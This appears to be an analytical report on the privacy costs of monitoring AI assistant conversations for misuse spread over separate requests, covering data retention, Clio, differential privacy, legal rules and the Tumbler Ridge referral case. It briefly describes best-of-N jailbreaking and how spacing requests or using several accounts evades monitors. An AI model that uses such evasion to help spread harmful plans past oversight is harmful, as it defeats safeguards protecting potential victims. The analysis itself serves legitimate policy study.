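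Reviewers face the same base rate as the detector. Suppose they judge 95 percent of both harmful and harmless cases correctly. They would confirm about 7 of the 8 harmful conversations, but also about 100 of the 2,000 harmless ones, so only 7 percent of the confirmed cases would actually be harmful. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would raise that to 58 percent if the two made independent mistakes, but their mistakes would probably overlap because both would be reading the same four questions about tickets. A reviewer who can see different evidence, such as payment records or links to known attackers, adds more.

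Suspending an account requires that kind of evidence, because an innocent person can lose their saved work and a tool they need for their job, while a determined forger may just open another account. Reporting someone to the police requires even stronger evidence, because a mistaken report can do harm that restoring an account won't undo.

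## What must be kept and read: the privacy cost

To connect a question about home printing with one about holograms a week earlier, a company has to have kept the earlier question. Nothing distinguished it from thousands of others when it arrived, so the company has to keep those too. How much it keeps depends on where it hopes to find a plan:

| Where the plan is | What the company keeps | For how long | Who or what reads it |
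|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The messages so far | Until the conversation ends | A monitor |
| One account | Earlier requests, or notes about them | At least as long as the plan takes | A monitor, and sometimes a human reviewer |
| Several accounts | Every user's requests, as text or embeddings | At least as long as the plan takes | A search system, a model that compares strangers' requests, and sometimes a human reviewer |

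Monitoring a single conversation reduces privacy only slightly, because the assistant already has to read the messages to answer them. Reading an account's history reveals much more. Searching across accounts intrudes further, because a model then reads one person's questions to interpret another's. Liao and colleagues, whose system searches across accounts, describe the stored histories as sensitive and treat the rules for keeping them as part of the safety design.

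A deletion date also limits what a company can detect. If it deletes requests after 30 days and a forger asks one ticket question every 11 days, the company will never have all four questions on record, because the first disappears three days before the fourth arrives.

### Retention in late 2026

The periods in this table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *API and data retention*, and from OpenAI's developer documentation. An API is the connection businesses use to build a model into their own software.

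| | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Claude's most capable models, API customers | 30 days | Text up to 2 years |
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Not kept | Suspected child abuse images |

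A flag, even a wrong one, can extend how long a conversation is kept from a month to two years. If a user has deleted a wrongly flagged chat, its score can be kept for five years after the text is gone, when nobody can reread the conversation to check the flag.

In 2025, Google's Gemini API terms allowed the company to keep prompts for 55 days to detect abuse. In the Gemini app, Google separated conversations that human reviewers had read from the user's account and kept them for up to three years.

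Employers may keep more data than the AI company needs for safety. Transcripts available to organizations through Anthropic's Compliance API, such as those from Claude Code on employees' machines, are kept for six years by default.

### What "zero retention" now means

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want an AI company to keep none of their data. Under a zero-retention contract, the company normally discards each prompt and answer after processing the request. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of flagged sessions for up to two years.

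In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. These include best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, and espionage and extortion campaigns like the one in 2025. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after it is flagged, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

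According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The rule was unpopular, and OpenAI soon offered an alternative. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see them. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity.

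Anthropic followed in September with a similar design, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The change only partly reversed Anthropic's retention requirement, though CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents it as a reversal. In December, Anthropic still required 30 days of retention for these models, with exceptions for eligible organizations.

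Both companies had concluded that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough. These arrangements changed who holds the data, but a bank's conversations still exist for a time, so a court, an insider or a thief might get them from the bank.

The new designs also make some misuse harder to detect. A system that reads only one customer's store can't connect requests that an attacker makes through stolen accounts at three different companies. Sending flags to the customer works well against someone using an employee's stolen password, but badly against someone who runs the company. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by receiving a signal itself, but a signal such as "fraud, moderate severity" doesn't distinguish a forger from someone writing an anti-fraud guide. An innocent customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the conversations that the system was supposed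 to keep private.

If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can also stop offering a customer particular models on zero-retention terms. Its staff may then read flagged content. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest business but also warns a dishonest one.

Consumers have much less choice, because these arrangements are for approved business customers. Someone using an ordinary account to ask about a medical problem or a divorce gets the standard terms.

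### Clio and the search for patterns in groups

A company can also look for patterns without having its staff read individual conversations. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. An encoder turns the summaries into embeddings, and the system groups similar ones.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
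4. The system removes groups with too few users or conversations.
5. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

Analysts then browse the groups instead of the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Anthropic also had a language model check for private information at each stage, and very little remained by the end. That is encouraging, but it depends on one model detecting private information that another failed to remove. A rare illness and a small town might together identify someone, even if neither detail looks private.

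Clio uncovered a plan spread over a network of automated accounts, which were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Their conversations looked harmless individually. Analysts may be able to notice such a pattern without knowing whose accounts are involved, but Anthropic removed the accounts, so it must have had some way to trace the pattern back to them.

The spam network was detectable because it was large. A forger who asked four questions would probably never appear in Clio's results, because Clio removes small groups to hide what individuals do.

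Later systems have extended the idea in different directions. In February 2025, Anthropic described hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This can reveal operations such as click farms, where many small actions are harmful only in bulk. Google researchers described Urania later that year, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the results. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two collections of conversations that differ only in one person's history. For any set of possible results *S*, the method *M* must satisfy

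$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more privacy. The same inequality limits how well anyone can recognize an individual's plan from the results. A detector that sees only these results can have a recall of at most *e^ε* times its false-positive rate. With *ε* at 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent, it could catch at most 0.54 percent of forgers. This limit applies to every detector, because differential privacy is designed to hide any one person's history. Differentially private results are therefore useful for learning what users do in general, but they can't identify which user is forging tickets.

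### The mosaic argument

Harmless facts can become revealing when combined, an idea American lawyers call the mosaic theory. Intelligence agencies used it in the 1970s and 1980s to justify withholding documents that looked harmless but that an enemy might piece together. It later became an argument for privacy. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that four weeks of GPS tracking reveals far more than any single car journey. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records.

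The case for monitoring decomposed requests relies on the same reasoning. But suppose another user asks whether ginger helps with nausea, how much coffee is safe, how parental leave works and which car seats fit a small car. A system that can connect the ticket questions can also infer that this user may be expecting a child.

Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, objected to the mosaic theory in 2012 because it gives courts no clear way to decide how many pieces make a mosaic. Designers of a monitor have the same difficulty in deciding how many requests it may combine before it intrudes too far on someone's privacy. Most people would probably want a different limit for requests about forgery than for requests about pregnancy.

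The inferences can be accurate. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that a model could distinguish gay from straight men by their Facebook Likes with an AUC of 0.88, although fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. Conversations with an assistant often contain more personal detail than Likes or Reddit comments.

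Wrong inferences can hurt people too. Someone who asks about the symptoms of bipolar disorder may have the condition, care for a relative who does, or be writing a novel. If a monitor has to write down the most likely purpose behind a set of questions, it may record an illness the user has never had.

### What people stop asking

Some users will avoid sensitive subjects if they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney tested this in 2016 using traffic to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. After news of mass surveillance by the US government broke in June 2013, views of these articles fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure. Most readers of these articles are presumably not terrorists, so much of the lost reading was probably legitimate.

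The effect on an assistant's users could be smaller, because government surveillance is more frightening than a company's misuse filter, or larger, because people tell assistants things they wouldn't type into an encyclopedia. Nobody seems to have measured it well.

Self-censorship would also make a user's plan harder to recognize. A guide-writer who worries about their requests being stored may leave out the venue, the employer and the reason for asking, the details that best distinguish a guide-writer from a forger.

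### When someone else wants the records

A court can order a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered the free service and most paid plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. Almost none of the people whose chats OpenAI preserved had anything to do with the dispute. The duty to keep new data ended that September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

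Police can also use the records. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included an image of people fleeing a fire, which he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. The image may be relevant alongside evidence about where he was and what he did, but a novelist writing about arson could have asked for the same one.

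Stored conversations can also leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Conversations kept to detect misuse would be especially attractive to a blackmailer, because the company may already have sorted users by how suspicious they seem.

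### Whether to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

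OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the shooter also had a second ChatGPT account, which was discovered only after the attack. The shooter had therefore kept using ChatGPT after the ban, when OpenAI could no longer observe them through the first account.

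OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for considering a referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said that it would refer the 2025 account under its new rules, The Logic reported. It still says it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others, and mental health experts help it judge difficult cases. In September 2026, British Columbia sued the company for failing to warn the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The province filed the suit in California, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

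The best argument for telling the police is that they may have other evidence. A dozen employees reading a transcript can't tell whether its author owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or has frightened a relative into calling for help. Police may be able to find out, and one of these facts could make a vague worry serious. A ban does nothing to protect potential victims and may remove the only warning anyone had. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious threats, which would spare companies from inventing their own standards.

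One argument against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police is that it would also cover people who describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction, venting, or frightened by their own thoughts. Very few of them would go on to attack anyone, so the police would mostly investigate harmless people. An armed officer at the door can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours openness about how companies make these decisions over wider reporting of users.

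Reporting can also discourage people from talking. Many US states require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone, a duty that grew out of a 1976 California ruling. In a 2014 study, Griffin Edwards compared states with and without a mandatory duty and estimated that these laws increased homicides by about 5 percent. One explanation is that some patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists stopped treating them. This is one statistical study, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the result suggests that a duty to warn could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

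Hindsight makes the Tumbler Ridge decision look easier than it was. To judge OpenAI's old threshold fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts its reviewers considered just as worrying and what happened to those users. OpenAI could publish the number of accounts it reviews and refers, and police could report how often a referral revealed a real danger. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is better.

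The case is also quite different from recognizing a plan split across separate requests, because this user described violence openly and the dispute is about how seriously to take it. A company that inferred a plan only by combining several harmless questions would have a much weaker reason to call the police.

### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies monitor for misuse but doesn't forbid it. A company needs a legal basis for processing the data, such as a legitimate interest, which can include preventing fraud. Under purpose limitation, it can't freely reuse records kept for safety for other purposes, such as targeting advertising. Data minimization means collecting no more than the purpose requires, and a related rule limits how long the company can keep the data. The law doesn't set a number of days, so a company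 that wants to keep data for 30 days should be able to show what it would miss with seven. Published tests rarely measure this.

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, political opinions, religion and sexuality. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this can include facts that someone could infer, such as a person's sexuality from their partner's name. The same rule could apply to inferences from a chat history.

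People also have a right not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule can still apply when a human reviews the decision. In 2023, the same court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By analogy, a monitor's score might count as one if reviewers nearly always follow it and users lose accounts they need for work. Declining to answer one question about holograms probably wouldn't be significant enough.

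The United States relies on narrower rules. The Stored Communications Act lets certain providers disclose messages if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, though it is less clear how the act applies to chatbots than to email. Federal law requires providers to report child abuse images they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for any. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

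If a broad American law required AI companies to search conversations for threats, prosecutors might lose the evidence those searches found. The Constitution's limits on searches mostly bind the government, so a company can usually scan its own service and pass on what it finds. But if the government compelled the scanning, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the police and had needed a warrant.

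A company that monitors its users and keeps the flags also keeps evidence of what it knew, which can be used against it in lawsuits like British Columbia's. If courts punish companies for failing to act on what they found but not for failing to look, some companies may decide to monitor their users less.

### What the technical remedies give up

Short retention is the simplest remedy, and it worked under the 2025 court order because OpenAI had nothing to preserve from zero-retention customers. But it also prevents a company from recognizing plans that unfold slowly. A company could instead delete the text quickly and keep only brief notes, as *Magnet* does with its list of capabilities that each user has obtained. The notes contain far less than the conversations, but "has obtained three of the four parts of a forgery plan" is still a damaging record to keep about someone writing a guide.

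Keeping only some of the traffic has a similar drawback. Under one of its private options, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. None of the four ticket questions is likely to trigger a flag, so the system would have them only if they happened to be sampled. If each request had an independent 10 percent chance of being sampled, the chance of keeping all four would be one in 10,000.

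**Storing embeddings instead of text** protects less than it seems to. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues built a program that guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the stored one, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly, and most of the ticket questions are shorter than that. The attack requires access to the encoder and works less well on long passages. The researchers also found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings made recovery much harder while barely affecting searches. With noisy embeddings, TwinGate could still block close matches, but Liao and colleagues' system would lose its language-model judge, because a language model can't read them as text.

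**Removing names** helps against casual snooping, but people often identify themselves by what they write. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town. A company could give each user a new random number every day so that nobody could assemble a long history, but then the monitor couldn't either, and it would have to link the ticket questions by their content alone.

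**Monitoring on the user's device** would make it possible to use a long history without sending it to the company. It could suit a parent who wants a warning about a child's conversations. It would do little to catch a forger, because someone who controls the device can delete the history or disable the monitor, and the device has no record of other accounts.

**Confidential computing** keeps the data on a server but processes it in a sealed part of the chip that the server's owner normally can't read. The user's software can check which program is running there before it provides a key. In principle, this preserves nearly all automated detection, including across accounts. The main loss is the staff's ability to investigate cases and correct the monitor's mistakes. However, in October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips with equipment that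 cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. Users also have to trust that the approved program looks only for what the company says it does.

**Limits on escalation** control when a person may look at a user's data. Apple proposed a strict limit in 2021 for detecting known child abuse images in iCloud photos. Its staff couldn't have decrypted any matches until an account had about 30. Apple calculated that this threshold would wrongly expose fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Critics objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the proposal in 2022. A threshold of 30 suits large collections of known images, but a forgery plan spread over four questions would never reach it. Lowering the threshold to four would expose many more innocent people.

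A monitor can also show a reviewer less of a conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites work finding that monitors often do better when they see less, and its own monitor that picks out quotes lost almost no accuracy. A human reviewer could start with a few suspicious quotes and ask for more only if they seemed serious. A model still has to read everything to choose the quotes, and quotes chosen for looking suspicious may leave out the sentence that explains why the user is asking.

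Independent audits of access logs can reveal whether employees opened conversations without a good reason. Audits can also test whether the company deleted records on time. To find out whether the monitor flags the wrong people, auditors would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong.
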